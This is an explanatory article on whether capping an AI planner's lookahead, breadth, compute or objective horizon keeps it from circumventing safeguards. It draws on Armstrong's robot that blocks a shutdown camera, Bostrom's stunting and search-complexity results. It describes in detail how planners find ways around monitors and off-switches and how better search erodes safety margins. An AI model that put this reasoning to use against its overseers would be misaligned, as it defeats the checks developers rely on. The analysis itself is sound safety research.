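# Limiting how far AI planners look ahead, to keep them from finding ways around safeguards

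## The proposal, and four kinds of limit

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses its actions by comparing possible sequences of actions. Chess programs do this by explicitly searching through positions. An agent built on a language model does this more loosely when it writes out several ways of tackling a job and picks one. A safeguard is any restriction that developers place on what a planner may do or reach, such as a permission, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a monitor or an off-switch. Sometimes a planner finds a circumvention, which is a plan that reaches the planner's goal by defeating or going around a safeguard.

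One family of proposals is meant to prevent this by limiting the planner's search. Circumventions tend to be longer or less obvious than honest plans, so a planner that searches little enough might find the honest plan and never reach the circumvention. Developers could shorten the planner's horizon, narrow its search, reduce its computing power, or build safeguards that take more steps to defeat. The idea goes back at least to 2014 and is still current. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) lists bounded-horizon planning, in which an agent optimizes over only k future steps, among the practical ways to keep a general AI system open to formal checking. With k steps, the tree of possible decisions is finite, so a checker can in principle examine all of it. The drawback, in the paper's words, is "strategic blindness to long-term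 consequences".

### Planning as search

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a toy model of the problem. A robot moves about a grid with six loose blocks and a hole in one corner. Its designers want exactly one block in the hole. As a safeguard, they installed a camera, pointed along the bottom row towards the hole, that switches the robot off when a block goes in.

The designers made the small mistake of allowing for some noise, so a block in the hole earns the robot its reward of 1 only with probability 0.99. One block is then worth 0.99 on average. Two blocks raise the chance of reward to 1 − 0.01², or 0.9999, and all six bring it within a trillionth of certainty. The camera should stop the robot long before that, but a block in the bottom row hides the hole from the camera, so the robot can then push in one block after another. The robot blocks the view only because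 that plan scores slightly higher, and a planner picks the plan with the highest score.

The writer Gwern turned the story into an exact specification, *DQN agent in toy control problem*, which can be used to illustrate the basic terms of planning. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. Here that means which of the 35 squares in a 5-by-7 grid hold blocks, which one holds the robot, and which are empty. Gwern puts the number of states at 3³⁵, about 5 × 10¹⁶, by letting each square be any of the three. But most of those states have several robots or none, and with one robot and at most six blocks there are only about 59 million. An *action* takes the world from one state to the next. The robot has two to four actions per turn, since it can step north, south, east or west and push a block ahead of it if there is room. A *plan* is a sequence of actions. The *branching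 factor* is the average number of options the planner considers at each step, so for this robot it is between two and four.

On Gwern's starting board, the robot stands in the top right corner, with a block directly beneath it and the hole at the bottom of the same column. The honest plan is to push the block south three times. A plan that gets two blocks past the camera takes eleven moves. The robot pushes the first block to the edge of the hole, steps aside to push a second block down into the bottom row as a screen, comes back to push the first into the hole, and then walks round to push in the second. With four options at every step, there are 64 possible sequences of three moves and about four million of eleven. A robot that compares only sequences of up to three moves will find the honest plan but cannot find the eleven-move plan.

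Armstrong also gives the robot a tiny penalty for each step. On this board the camera trick adds eight moves and raises expected reward by 0.0099 before penalties, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 0.0012 a step. Whether the robot uses the trick therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as on its ability to find the longer route.

### What has to be true for this to work

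As a case for safety, the proposal rests on three premises:

1. Every circumvention lies beyond some limit on the planner's search.
2. The planner really does stay within that limit.
3. The tasks people want done lie within it.

The word "every" makes the premise hard to satisfy. Suppose someone leaves a block lying in the bottom row before the robot starts. The three honest pushes no longer trip the camera, and the robot can carry on from there without having planned anything clever. So the length of the shortest way round depends on details of the environment that perhaps nobody has checked. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers an intuition that favours the premise, which is that discovering reward hacking (earning high reward by behaviour the designers did not want) takes more optimization pressure than discovering the behaviour they did want.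 That seems right for typical cases, but the premise as stated allows no exceptions.

*MONA* (2025), which presents a method for training agents on near-term outcomes, takes a similar view. It argues that long-term reward hacks are hard to find in the real world, and that short-sighted agents seem highly unlikely to find and exploit them without explicit planning. But an appendix explains that this falls short of a proof, because less myopic optimization does not always lead to more reward. It gives a decision problem in which a less myopic agent ends up with a lower total. The length of a system's horizon is therefore not enough to determine which reward hacks it will avoid.

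Whether the planner stays within its limit is a tricky engineering question, because a number in the code caps only the search happening at that moment, not what the planner has already learned. Gwern observes that even a learner with no model of its surroundings could discover the camera trick by trial and error if it ran long enough. By about 30,000 actions, Gwern's own learning agent seemed to have learned to move a block into the bottom row first, compared with 3,000 for simply pushing a block into the hole, though Gwern adds that it is hard to tell what the network is doing.

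The robot also shows how usefulness and safety can conflict. A lookahead of three to ten moves is long enough for the honest plan but too short for the eleven-move trick. If the same robot is instead asked to put the block at the far left of the board in the hole, it needs fifteen moves, even without trickery. A cap of ten rules out this new job, but raising the cap to fifteen would also let the robot find the eleven-move trick when it returns to its old job.

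### Objective horizon, lookahead depth, breadth, compute budget

"Searching less" can mean at least four different kinds of limit, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them as the same.

- *Objective horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count in the objective that developers optimize the planner for. If only the first three moves count for the robot, a second block at move eleven earns nothing, and blocking the camera is wasted effort.
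- *Lookahead depth* is how many steps ahead the planner simulates or reasons before it acts. With a depth of ten, the robot would still gain from the eleven-move plan but can't examine it.
- *Breadth* is how many alternative plans the planner considers. A robot that keeps only the few most promising beginnings at each step will probably drop the camera trick early, because turning aside when the first block is already at the brink of the hole looks like a loss.
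- *Compute budget* is the total computation, reasoning text or running time the planner may spend on a task. A robot that can afford to check a million sequences cannot get through all four million of length eleven. It might still be lucky.

Cutting the objective horizon removes the planner's reason to circumvent a safeguard. The other three limits leave the reason in place but keep the planner from finding out how. This matters when a limit loosens. A robot that gains nothing from a second block is harmless even if someone doubles its computing power, whereas one that would gain is safe only while its search stays too small to find the way.

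A compute budget is the loosest of the four limits because it fixes neither depth nor breadth. The planner can use the same budget on many short plans or a few very long ones. The plans it tries first therefore matter a great deal, and they depend on its proposal distribution, the probabilities with which it generates candidate plans before comparing them. If blocking the camera is among the first plans it generates, even a tight budget won't stop the planner from finding it.

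The literature uses "horizon" in more than one sense. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines the planning horizon as how far the agent "looks into the future" when deciding, which is lookahead depth. In its example, a doctor with time for one test before treatment plans over two stages. It calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "greedy or myopic". In *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), the horizon is the number of stages over which the agent's performance is evaluated, which is the objective horizon. With a finite horizon of T stages, the planner usually maximizes the expected total reward up to stage T. With an infinite horizon, it commonly maximizes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive stages and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards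 count for less. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value if γ is 0.99, and for almost nothing if γ is 0.5.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) distinguishes two readings of a finite optimization horizon H. H can be the length of the episode, or it can be the depth of planning, in which case the agent may go on acting long after H steps, or forever. *POMRL* (2022) uses one discount factor for judging an agent and a separate, smaller one for guiding its planning, and *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) cites earlier work that takes a similar approach. The aim of this work is better performance. A planner with a rough model of the world can do better by looking less far ahead, because errors in the model accumulate with each simulated step. A cap on lookahead may therefore do no harm to performance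 at first, or even improve it. In *POMRL*, though, the best planning horizon grows as the agent gathers more data, so a cap that did no harm with a poor model starts to reduce performance as the model improves.

DeepMind's report distinguishes between limiting an agent's optimization and limiting its planning horizon, and DeepMind is more skeptical of the first. Limiting optimization in general restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and DeepMind does not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance. Myopic training, which optimizes only for the immediate or very near future, preserves performance over short periods. However, a naive version might produce agents that cannot plan for the long term, which would rule out many of their intended uses.

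*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the most direct proposal to cap lookahead. Its agent acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, using a world model that the designer has cut off at that point. Holtman gives three reasons for the limit. First, the agent never starts a project that takes more than N steps to produce a benefit, so its overseers can more easily work out what its actions are for. Second, a reward function that is wrong about the far future does no immediate harm. Third, in an all-out fight, human opponents can exploit the agent's short planning horizon. The first two reasons mostly concern what the agent is motivated to do, and the third concerns what it is able to do. In Holtman's design, N limits both because the model leaves out everything after step N, so nothing later can add to the score. Shortening the lookahead therefore also shortens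 the objective, which is not true of many other planners.

### Two hard cases

A planner can have distant goals but look only a few steps ahead. Programmers have long known that a short search works much better if the planner can also estimate how good the position is where the search stops. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this in a safety mechanism, where a planner takes over when a learned agent is about to do something dangerous. The planner scores each candidate plan by adding the discounted rewards of the first n steps to the agent's own learned estimate of the long-term value near the end of the plan. The paper includes this estimate expressly to keep the planner from returning myopic plans. In a test with lookahead depths of 1, 5 and 9, depth 5 did much better than depth 1, both in reward and in how often the safety mechanism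 had to step in, while depths 5 and 9 ended up performing equally well.

With a lookahead of one move, the camera robot will still block the camera, one sensible-looking move at a time, if it has an estimate, learned from earlier runs, that rates boards with a block in the bottom row highly. Its lookahead depth is 1, but its objective horizon is unchanged, and the estimate supplies the knowledge that would otherwise have come from deep search. A depth limit therefore protects against circumventions the planner would have to discover on the spot, but much less against those whose value it has already learned.

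If the settings are reversed, nothing counts after one hour, but the search within that hour goes deep. The short objective removes some motives, because the planner has no use for money that arrives next week or for quietly gaining access that only helps it next month. But any circumvention that benefits it within the hour is as attractive as before, and the deep search can find it. An hour can also hold many steps. The camera robot needs eleven, and a software agent that acts every second can take 3,600, or more if it gets faster.

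*Task (AI goal)*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates how little a deadline may restrain a planner. A magic broomstick has to fill a cauldron before 1pm. The utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full and 0 otherwise. But the broomstick maximizes *expected* utility, and it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket makes success slightly more probable, so it keeps pouring and floods the workshop. As with Armstrong's robot and its blocks, the deadline doesn't prevent this. Arbital's remedy is to change the decision rule so that any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 is acceptable, which leaves the broomstick no reason for further effort. The new rule no longer requires flooding the workshop, but it still permits it. It also permits damage after 1pm, because a planner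 that attaches no value to what happens later has no reason to avoid causing harm then.

### Bostrom's stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known early form in *Superintelligence* (2014). His ninth chapter sorts ways of controlling a very capable AI into two groups, limiting what the system can do and shaping what it is motivated to do. He calls one method in the first group stunting. John Danaher, in a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the examples of running the AI on slow hardware, reducing its memory, or restricting the data it can process. Slow hardware is effectively a compute budget, and a small memory works in much the same way. Restricting data limits what the planner knows rather than how much it searches. Bostrom has doubts about restricting data because a strong reasoner may infer a great deal from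 data that look narrow.

Bostrom's main objection to stunting is that an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicaps. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the chapter, describes the difficulty as finding a level at which the AI is useful but can't improve itself out of its makers' control. In terms of the three premises, Bostrom doubts that any setting is both tight enough to exclude every circumvention and loose enough to allow the useful work. The camera robot has such a setting for one job but loses it when it takes on a second. This doesn't settle the matter for real systems, but it suggests that the answer will vary with the job, and that finding a single setting for a general-purpose planner is the hardest version of the problem. The post also raises the question of whether it helps or hurts that an AI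 has many capabilities at different levels. It could do either, since a developer would have more settings to adjust but could get any of them wrong.

The same post raises the concern that capability control in general only delays the problem, because someone else will build an unrestricted system and the restricted one will fall behind. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI could be almost as useful as one that shared its makers' goals, or could at least help them reach a more stable situation.

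Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, suggested capping an AI's computing power and memory by reference to human intellectual limits, so that it does not exceed human abilities by several orders of magnitude. This answer to Bostrom's dilemma has the merit of naming a level. The first premise remains doubtful, though, because people with ordinary minds get around safeguards all the time and would have no difficulty with Armstrong's camera.

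Bostrom's chapter also contains a precursor of the short objective horizon, under the separate heading of incentives. The AI values only secret reward tokens, which its makers hand over one at a time. The first token brings 99 percent of all the utility the AI can ever get, the second brings 99 percent of what remains, and so on. The next token is therefore always worth 99 percent of the remaining utility, and everything after it is worth 1 percent. Bostrom supposes that the risk of losing the next token is at least 2 percent if the AI misbehaves and less than 1 percent if it cooperates. The extra risk lowers the AI's expected utility by about 0.99 percent of what remains. A long-term scheme could secure at most the last 1 percent, and a cooperative AI would get nearly all of that anyway, so cooperating is slightly better for the AI. But this arrangement still leaves the AI caring strongly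 about the next token. As Danaher relates, Bostrom worried that it might come to distrust the people who hand out the tokens, or fear that they would become incapacitated, and take dangerous precautions.

### Bounded tasks and bounded services

Two later ideas sound similar but put the bounds elsewhere. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of a task. Arbital defines a task as a goal that an AI can achieve as fully as possible while working on only a bounded region of space, "for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort". The limit on time resembles an objective horizon. The limit on effort is a property of the goal rather than a compute budget. Past a certain point more effort brings no improvement, so a planner has no reason to spend more. Arbital's *Limited AGI* classes this "taskishness" as a hybrid of alignment and limitation, because it requires the AI to "only want or try to do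 a bounded amount". The requirement also applies to the AI's subprocesses, since an AI with a perfectly bounded goal may still contain one that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as it possibly can.

The other related idea is Eric Drexler's view of AI as a collection of services. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described the AI systems of the time as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He was describing how AI already worked more than proposing a rule for making it safe. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a LessWrong wiki entry about his work, gives a tidier definition, in which a service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. The long report that followed the talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), has a chapter on "useful, bounded services" and argues for restricting resources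 and information at the boundaries of a system.

Drexler wants the system inside those boundaries to be capable. He thinks safe focus on a task is compatible with very broad knowledge of the world, and his example is translation, which gets better the more the translator knows. He also regards strong optimization as a constraint in itself, because a system heavily optimized for one bounded task has little capacity left for anything else. Bostrom's stunting and DeepMind's limited optimization are both based on the opposite assumption, that a planner becomes safer as its search gets weaker.

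## How hard a circumvention is to find

The proposal's first premise is that every circumvention lies beyond some limit on the planner's search. Whether that is true depends on how we measure distance. The simplest measure is the number of steps. A planner with b options at every step, and no idea which of them are good, faces bᵈ possible sequences of d steps. If it can examine C sequences, it can check every plan up to about log C / log b steps long. With b = 10, it can check all six-step plans by examining a million sequences, and all nine-step plans by examining a billion.

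Each extra step in the shortest circumvention path multiplies the planner's work by b, so with these numbers a thousandfold increase in computing extends the planner's reach by only three steps. If real planners searched blindly, a gap of a few steps between the planner's reach and the shortest circumvention path would be a comfortable safety margin.

But bᵈ can greatly overestimate the work even a blind search has to do, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same state. For example, the camera robot returns to where it started if it steps north and then south. With four options per move, there are about 67 million sequences of thirteen moves but only about 59 million states of the board, so a search that keeps track of the states it has already examined never has to examine more than about 59 million, however long the plan. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) give an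 extreme example in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, where one of the two options at every step leads back to the start. A search that discards repeated states then has to examine only 2d nodes instead of 2ᵈ, or 60 instead of about a billion for a plan of thirty steps.

### Twelve steps with ten options each

Suppose the shortest circumvention takes twelve steps and the planner has ten options at each. The amount of work needed to find it varies enormously with the method:

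| Method | Work |
|---|---|
| Blind search | 10¹² sequences |
| Search from both ends | about 2 × 10⁶ states |
| Four composite actions, chosen from 20 | 160,000 sequences |
| Learned policy, each right step has probability 0.5 | at most about 49,000 node expansions |
| Learned policy, each right step has probability 0.9 | at most about 43 node expansions |

*Search from both ends* runs one search forward from the starting state and another backward from the goal until they meet. Each has to cover only six steps, so the work is 10⁶ + 10⁶. The planner must know the final state in enough detail to search backward from it. It must also be able to work out which states could have come just before a given state, and there should not be many more than ten of these. It needs enough memory to store about a million states so that it can detect when the two searches meet. The camera robot could probably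 do all this on its small board. A software agent on an unfamiliar network usually can't list the states that might have come before the one it wants, but it can still reason backward informally by asking what would have to be true for a door to be open.

Cryptographers tried to strengthen ciphers by encrypting everything twice with separate keys, but this adds little protection against an attacker who has a message in both plain and encrypted form. The attacker can encrypt from one end, decrypt from the other, and look for a match in the middle. With two keys of k bits each, this takes about 2 × 2ᵏ operations, compared with 2²ᵏ to try every combination. This is the main reason people don't use double DES, which applies the old standard cipher DES twice. Triple DES has 168 bits of key, but an attacker with enough memory can break it in about 2¹¹² operations. Requiring more steps to get around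 a safeguard may likewise add much less protection than designers expect.

*Composite actions* are sequences of steps that the planner treats as single moves. If it has 20 of them, each three steps long, then a twelve-step plan takes four choices from 20, which gives 20⁴, or 160,000, possible plans. The planner can find a twelve-step circumvention this way only if all four of its pieces are among the 20. There are 1,000 possible three-step sequences, so the set contains only 2 percent of them. If the four pieces were random sequences, all four would be in the set about once in six million cases. Composite actions therefore make it much easier to find circumventions made of familiar routines, such as logging in, copying a file and running a script, but hardly help with any others.

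A planner needs even less search if the plan has recognizable milestones. With a milestone after every three steps, it can solve four small problems of 1,000 sequences each, or 4,000 in total. This works only if the planner can tell when it has reached a milestone and reaching the next one doesn't require undoing the last. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of how agents learn to break tasks into parts, reports that language models can divide very hard exploration problems, such as collecting diamonds in the game Minecraft, into achievable milestones, and can recombine a library of existing skills into new ones.

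### What a learned policy does to the numbers

The last two rows of the table come from Levin tree search, which Orseau and colleagues introduced. It uses a policy, the planner's proposal distribution, to assign a probability to each option at each step. The probability π of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The search keeps a list of unfinished plans and always expands the one with the lowest value of d/π, where d is the plan's length. Expanding a plan means checking whether it has reached the goal and, if not, adding each of its possible one-step extensions to the list.

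Orseau and colleagues prove that this search reaches a plan of length d and probability π after at most about d/π expansions. Let c be d/π for that plan. Everything the search expands before the plan has a d/π of at most c, so the length of each explored branch is at most c times its probability. The branches are alternatives to one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and their lengths to at most c. In the twelve-step case, c is 12 × 2¹², or 49,152, if each right step has probability 0.5. If each has probability 0.9, c is 12 / 0.9¹², or about 42.5, so the search makes at most 43 expansions, counting the starting point.

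Raising the planner's chance of guessing each step correctly from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the search needed to find the same twelve-step circumvention in the same environment by a factor of more than a thousand. The improvement applies at every step, so it matters more for longer plans. A safety margin measured in steps can therefore disappear when a planner gets better at guessing.

The method requires the planner to predict where each sequence of steps leads without carrying it out, so the environment must be deterministic, or the planner must at least have a good model of it. The planner must also be able to detect when a sequence succeeds, and it needs memory in proportion to the number of nodes it expands. The policy must not give any of the right steps a probability too close to zero, since one such step can keep the search from ever finding the plan.

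Because of that last requirement, developers might make a circumvention harder to find by training a planner to give some crucial step almost no probability. The protection is limited, though, because the planner can easily get around a gap in its policy by mixing in a little randomness. Suppose training has reduced one of the twelve steps to zero and left the other eleven at 0.9. If the planner spreads 1 percent of its probability evenly over all ten options, the missing step rises to 0.001, the others fall to 0.892, and the bound is about 42,000 expansions. Removing one step from the policy therefore raises the bound about a thousandfold, which is worth having but still leaves it far below 10¹².

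Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle much like the camera robot's world, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Blind search, limited to 100,000 expansions per level, solved 88 levels. Levin tree search with a trained neural network as its policy solved all 1,000, including 950 with an average of about 168 expansions. Adding 1 percent noise to the policy reduced the total from 6.6 million expansions to 5.0 million, mostly because the hardest levels took fewer expansions.

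The expansion counts understate the total compute, because they leave out the 3.5 billion steps the network had practised beforehand. During training, the network solved only about the easiest 65 percent of levels without search. A moderate amount of search was enough to solve the rest, so a planner that never came across a circumvention in training might still find one with a moderate search budget.

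A better search algorithm can't always make up for a bad policy. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) cites a result that, for any policy, there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of d/π expansions in the worst case, where d is the depth of the solution and π is the probability the policy assigns to it. This gives some support to the idea that improbable circumventions are hard to find, but it doesn't show whether a particular circumvention belongs to one of those hard sets.

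The bound holds for any tree, so it also applies to planners that reason in text. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses Levin tree search with a language model, where each node is a "thought" and the search can call the model only a limited number of times.

Many agents generate complete plans one after another instead of building a search tree. The chance that any one plan contains a circumvention then depends on the combined probability of all circumventions. If a thousand circumventions each have a probability of one in a million, an agent comes up with one of them about once in a thousand plans. Orseau and colleagues show that this kind of sampling can be exponentially faster than Levin tree search when there are many solutions, each improbable. So developers can't conclude that circumvention is unlikely just because each circumvention they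 know of is very unlikely.

### The effective horizon

In all these calculations, the planner learns nothing useful until it reaches the goal. In practice, rewards along the way often guide it there. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure of difficulty that accounts for these rewards, based on a simple learning method. At each point in an episode, the method tries every possible sequence of k actions m times, taking random actions after each try until the episode ends, and averages the rewards for each sequence. It then settles on the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next point.

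With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps in total. The number of random continuations, m, can be written as a power of A too, which turns the cost into T²Aᴴ with

H = minₖ (k + log mₖ / log A).

Here mₖ is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the method at least an even chance of finding the best behaviour when it looks k steps ahead. H, the effective horizon, is roughly how far ahead one has to search exhaustively if one uses random play to estimate the value of what follows. It is a property of the environment and its rewards, not a limit that anyone sets.

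In the twelve-step example, suppose that looking one step ahead with 100 random continuations is enough. Then H = 1 + 2 = 3, and the method takes 144 × 1,000 = 144,000 steps. The worst case for an environment of this size is about 6 × 10¹² steps.

H is about as large as T when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, and the problem is then as hard as blind search. If every right action earns a reward, H is small and barely depends on T. It stays small even if all those rewards come together at the end, because playing randomly to the end of the episode still scores higher on average after a good start than after a bad one. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. Two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each solved this shortened game in under 1.5 million training steps, while the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵.

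Laidlaw and colleagues then computed H-based estimates for 155 deterministic environments (Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds) and compared them with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. The rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case formula, which uses only the number of actions and the episode length. This is good evidence that those two quantities alone predict difficulty poorly, at least for agents that learn by trial and error. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could behave optimally by choosing whichever action led to the best results when followed by random play.

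A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness by giving the environments a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action. More than half of them were still nearly solvable by the same one-step rule. The paper also shows that the effective horizon H grows as the gain from the best action shrinks. If that action beats the next best by a margin Δ, with total reward scaled between 0 and 1, then H is roughly k + log(1/Δ²) / log A. The camera trick raises the robot's expected reward by only 0.0099. Even if random play preserved that whole difference, detecting it would add between six and seven steps to the effective horizon.

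A circumvention is harder to learn when it brings no reward until it is complete, and when it brings only slightly more reward than doing the task as intended. Rewards for partial success make it easier to learn, so a long circumvention of a safeguard that fails gradually may be easier to learn than a short circumvention of one that fails all at once.

Nobody can calculate the effective horizon, H, for a real computer system, because the calculation needs a complete table of states and actions. H also leaves out generalization, which means applying what worked in one state to similar states. An agent that generalizes well can therefore do better than H would indicate.

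### Worst cases and single cases

Complexity theorists study how hard planning is for any possible method. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a simple kind of planning problem in which the world consists of n conditions that are each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which make conditions true or false. There are 2ⁿ possible states, and the length of the shortest plan can grow exponentially with n. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody expects to find a method that solves every case quickly. The problem is PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects, and so is deciding whether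 there is a plan of at most k steps. The exact difficulty with one precondition and one effect is still an open question, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹*.

These results are about the worst cases in an infinite family of problems, so they don't show how hard it is for a planner to find a circumvention in a particular developer's system. That system may be an easy case. Bylander notes that planners can solve most problems efficiently under certain assumptions about how the problems arise, and that subgoals and abstraction can also make search efficient.

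The results may be a bigger problem for developers than for planners. A developer who wants to show that there is no circumvention of k steps or fewer has to solve the same general problem and get a reliable negative answer. A planner only has to find one circumvention, and it can give up on hard cases without losing much.

In *The Complexity of Planning Revisited*, Bäckström, Chen and colleagues (2012) tried to explain why planning is often easier than theory predicts. They treated the length k of the plan separately from the size n of the problem. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some method solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where c is a constant and f can be any computable function. The time may grow very quickly as the plan gets longer, but for a fixed plan length it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Planning in general almost certainly isn't fixed-parameter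 tractable, but it is if no two actions can set the same variable to the same value. Similar conditions hold in many of the logistics problems that researchers use to test planners. In *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning*, Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues (2013) fully classified the difficulty of planning in these terms under two well-known families of restrictions.

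A large, complicated environment makes circumventions harder to find by blind search, since more options mean a larger b. Under the right restrictions, size adds much less protection, which matters because developers might hope to rely on it. A "tractable" search can still require an enormous amount of computation. For twelve steps, the bound in the proof by Bäckström and colleagues allows a search tree of about 10²⁵³ nodes, far more than the 10¹² sequences of a blind search with ten options. A developer therefore can't tell from the label "tractable" or "intractable" whether a given amount of computation is enough to find a specific plan in a specific system.

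### Steps, description length and probability

There are at least three ways to measure how far away a circumvention is. The first is the number of steps in the plan. The second is description length, which is how much text it takes to specify the plan completely, for example as a computer program. The third is the plan's probability under the planner's proposal distribution.

The number of steps in a circumvention can be a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Trying every code on a bicycle lock with four numbered dials may take 10,000 attempts, but the plan fits into one sentence and is about the first thing anyone would think of. A random twelve-character password takes only twelve keystrokes to type, but with 95 characters to choose from, there are about 5 × 10²³ possibilities, and no description of the right one is much shorter than the password itself. A lookahead limit of 100 steps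 would rule out the easy plan and allow the hard one. If the planner has read a file containing the password, typing it still takes twelve keystrokes, but "use the password in the file" is a short description and an obvious idea.

Description length matters for planners that can write programs. There are about 2ᴸ programs of L bits, so a planner that can express its plan in 20 bits will find it among about a million programs, whether the plan takes ten steps or ten thousand. The planner also has to run those programs, which may take a long time. Probability is closely related to description length, because a plan with probability π needs about log₂(1/π) bits in a code designed for that planner. The twelve-step plan takes about 40 bits if all ten options are equally likely at each step, 12 bits if each right step has probability 0.5, and less than 2 bits if each has probability 0.9.

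Researchers who build training tasks for AI agents also distinguish a task's difficulty from its length. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), which presents a way of adjusting how many steps an agent may take during training, notes that a conceptually simple task, such as going through a list, may need many calls to other software, while a hard one may need only a few steps. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against making tasks harder simply by making them longer. It describes alternatives such as adding permissions, constraints that depend on the current state, and irreversible actions.

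Of the three measures, probability is the most informative about what a given planner will find, but it applies only to that planner. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of measuring a task's difficulty by how often some model solves it, because the result partly reflects that model's weaknesses. It proposes using a reference distribution based on broad knowledge of the world instead. That makes sense for comparing tasks, but a safety assessment needs the model-specific number, because a circumvention that is hard for most planners may be easy for the one in use.

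Familiarity with the environment also matters. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found that language-model agents did much worse in Sokoban, Sudoku and a grid game called FrozenLake than in environments whose states looked more like what the models already knew. An unusual safeguard would probably also be harder to get around than a standard one that takes the same number of steps to circumvent, at least until descriptions of it appear in training data.

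A cap on lookahead depth limits the number of steps in a plan, so its strength depends on what counts as a step. With a cap of ten, a planner can't examine a twelve-step circumvention one action at a time, but it can if it has four composite actions that together cover the twelve steps. Limits on breadth and computation instead mostly exclude low-probability plans, even short ones.

### The shortest path anyone knows of

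To judge the safety margin, a developer would need to know the length of the shortest circumvention path. Usually the developer knows only the shortest path anyone has found, which gives an upper bound on the true length. A shorter path may still exist, however many searches have failed to find one.

The Sokoban experiment gives an idea of how large the error can be. Orseau and colleagues compared their method, Levin tree search, with LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner. Both solved all 1,000 levels, but LAMA's solutions averaged 51.6 moves and Levin tree search's averaged 39.8. Someone who had only LAMA's results would have overestimated the distance by about 30 percent or more on average. Even shorter solutions may exist, because neither program looks for the minimum.

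A true lower bound requires an exhaustive search or a proof. This is feasible for the camera robot, where confirming that no trick takes fewer than eleven moves would mean checking about a million sequences of ten moves. The twelve-step example would require checking 10¹¹ sequences. The checker can reduce that number by discarding repeated states or searching from both ends, since neither method skips a possible circumvention. A learned policy doesn't help in the same way, because the checker must eventually examine the improbable plans as well. So a planner might find a circumvention after 43 expansions in a space that a checker would need billions of expansions to search fully.

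Even an exhaustive search covers only the states and actions on the checker's list. If the list includes only boards that start with an empty bottom row, the search doesn't check what happens when someone has left a block there. Nobody has a complete list for a real computer system, with its bugs and connections to other systems. A developer can sometimes prove that a particular component works as specified, but a planner may find a way around that component.

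Probability is somewhat easier to bound, because developers can run the planner many times and count the circumventions. If 3,000 independent runs produce none, developers can be about 95 percent confident that the chance per run is below 0.1 percent for that planner on those tasks. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the planner would fail to find a circumvention if it searched harder. The twelve-step plan with probability 0.5 at each step turns up on average once in 4,096 samples, so 3,000 runs would miss it almost half the time. Levin tree search with the same policy would find it within about 49,000 expansions.

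## Objectives that ignore the distant future

Developers can shorten the objective horizon gradually, with a discount factor, or abruptly, with a cut-off after which nothing counts. Either method removes some of the planner's reasons to get around safeguards.

### Discounts and cut-offs

With a discount factor γ, the weights of successive rewards (1, γ, γ² and so on) add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter much to the planner. This is 2 steps for γ = 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) calls this the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity, a measure of how hard an environment is, so "discount horizon" is a safer name.

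Rewards beyond the discount horizon can still affect the planner's choices. With γ = 0.99, about 37 percent of the total weight lies more than 100 steps away. A smaller γ makes the weights shrink faster, but they never reach zero unless γ is zero. Even with γ = 0.5, a reward of two million 20 steps away outweighs a reward of 1 now. A cut-off after step N gives every later reward a weight of zero, so none of them can affect the planner's choices, whatever their size.

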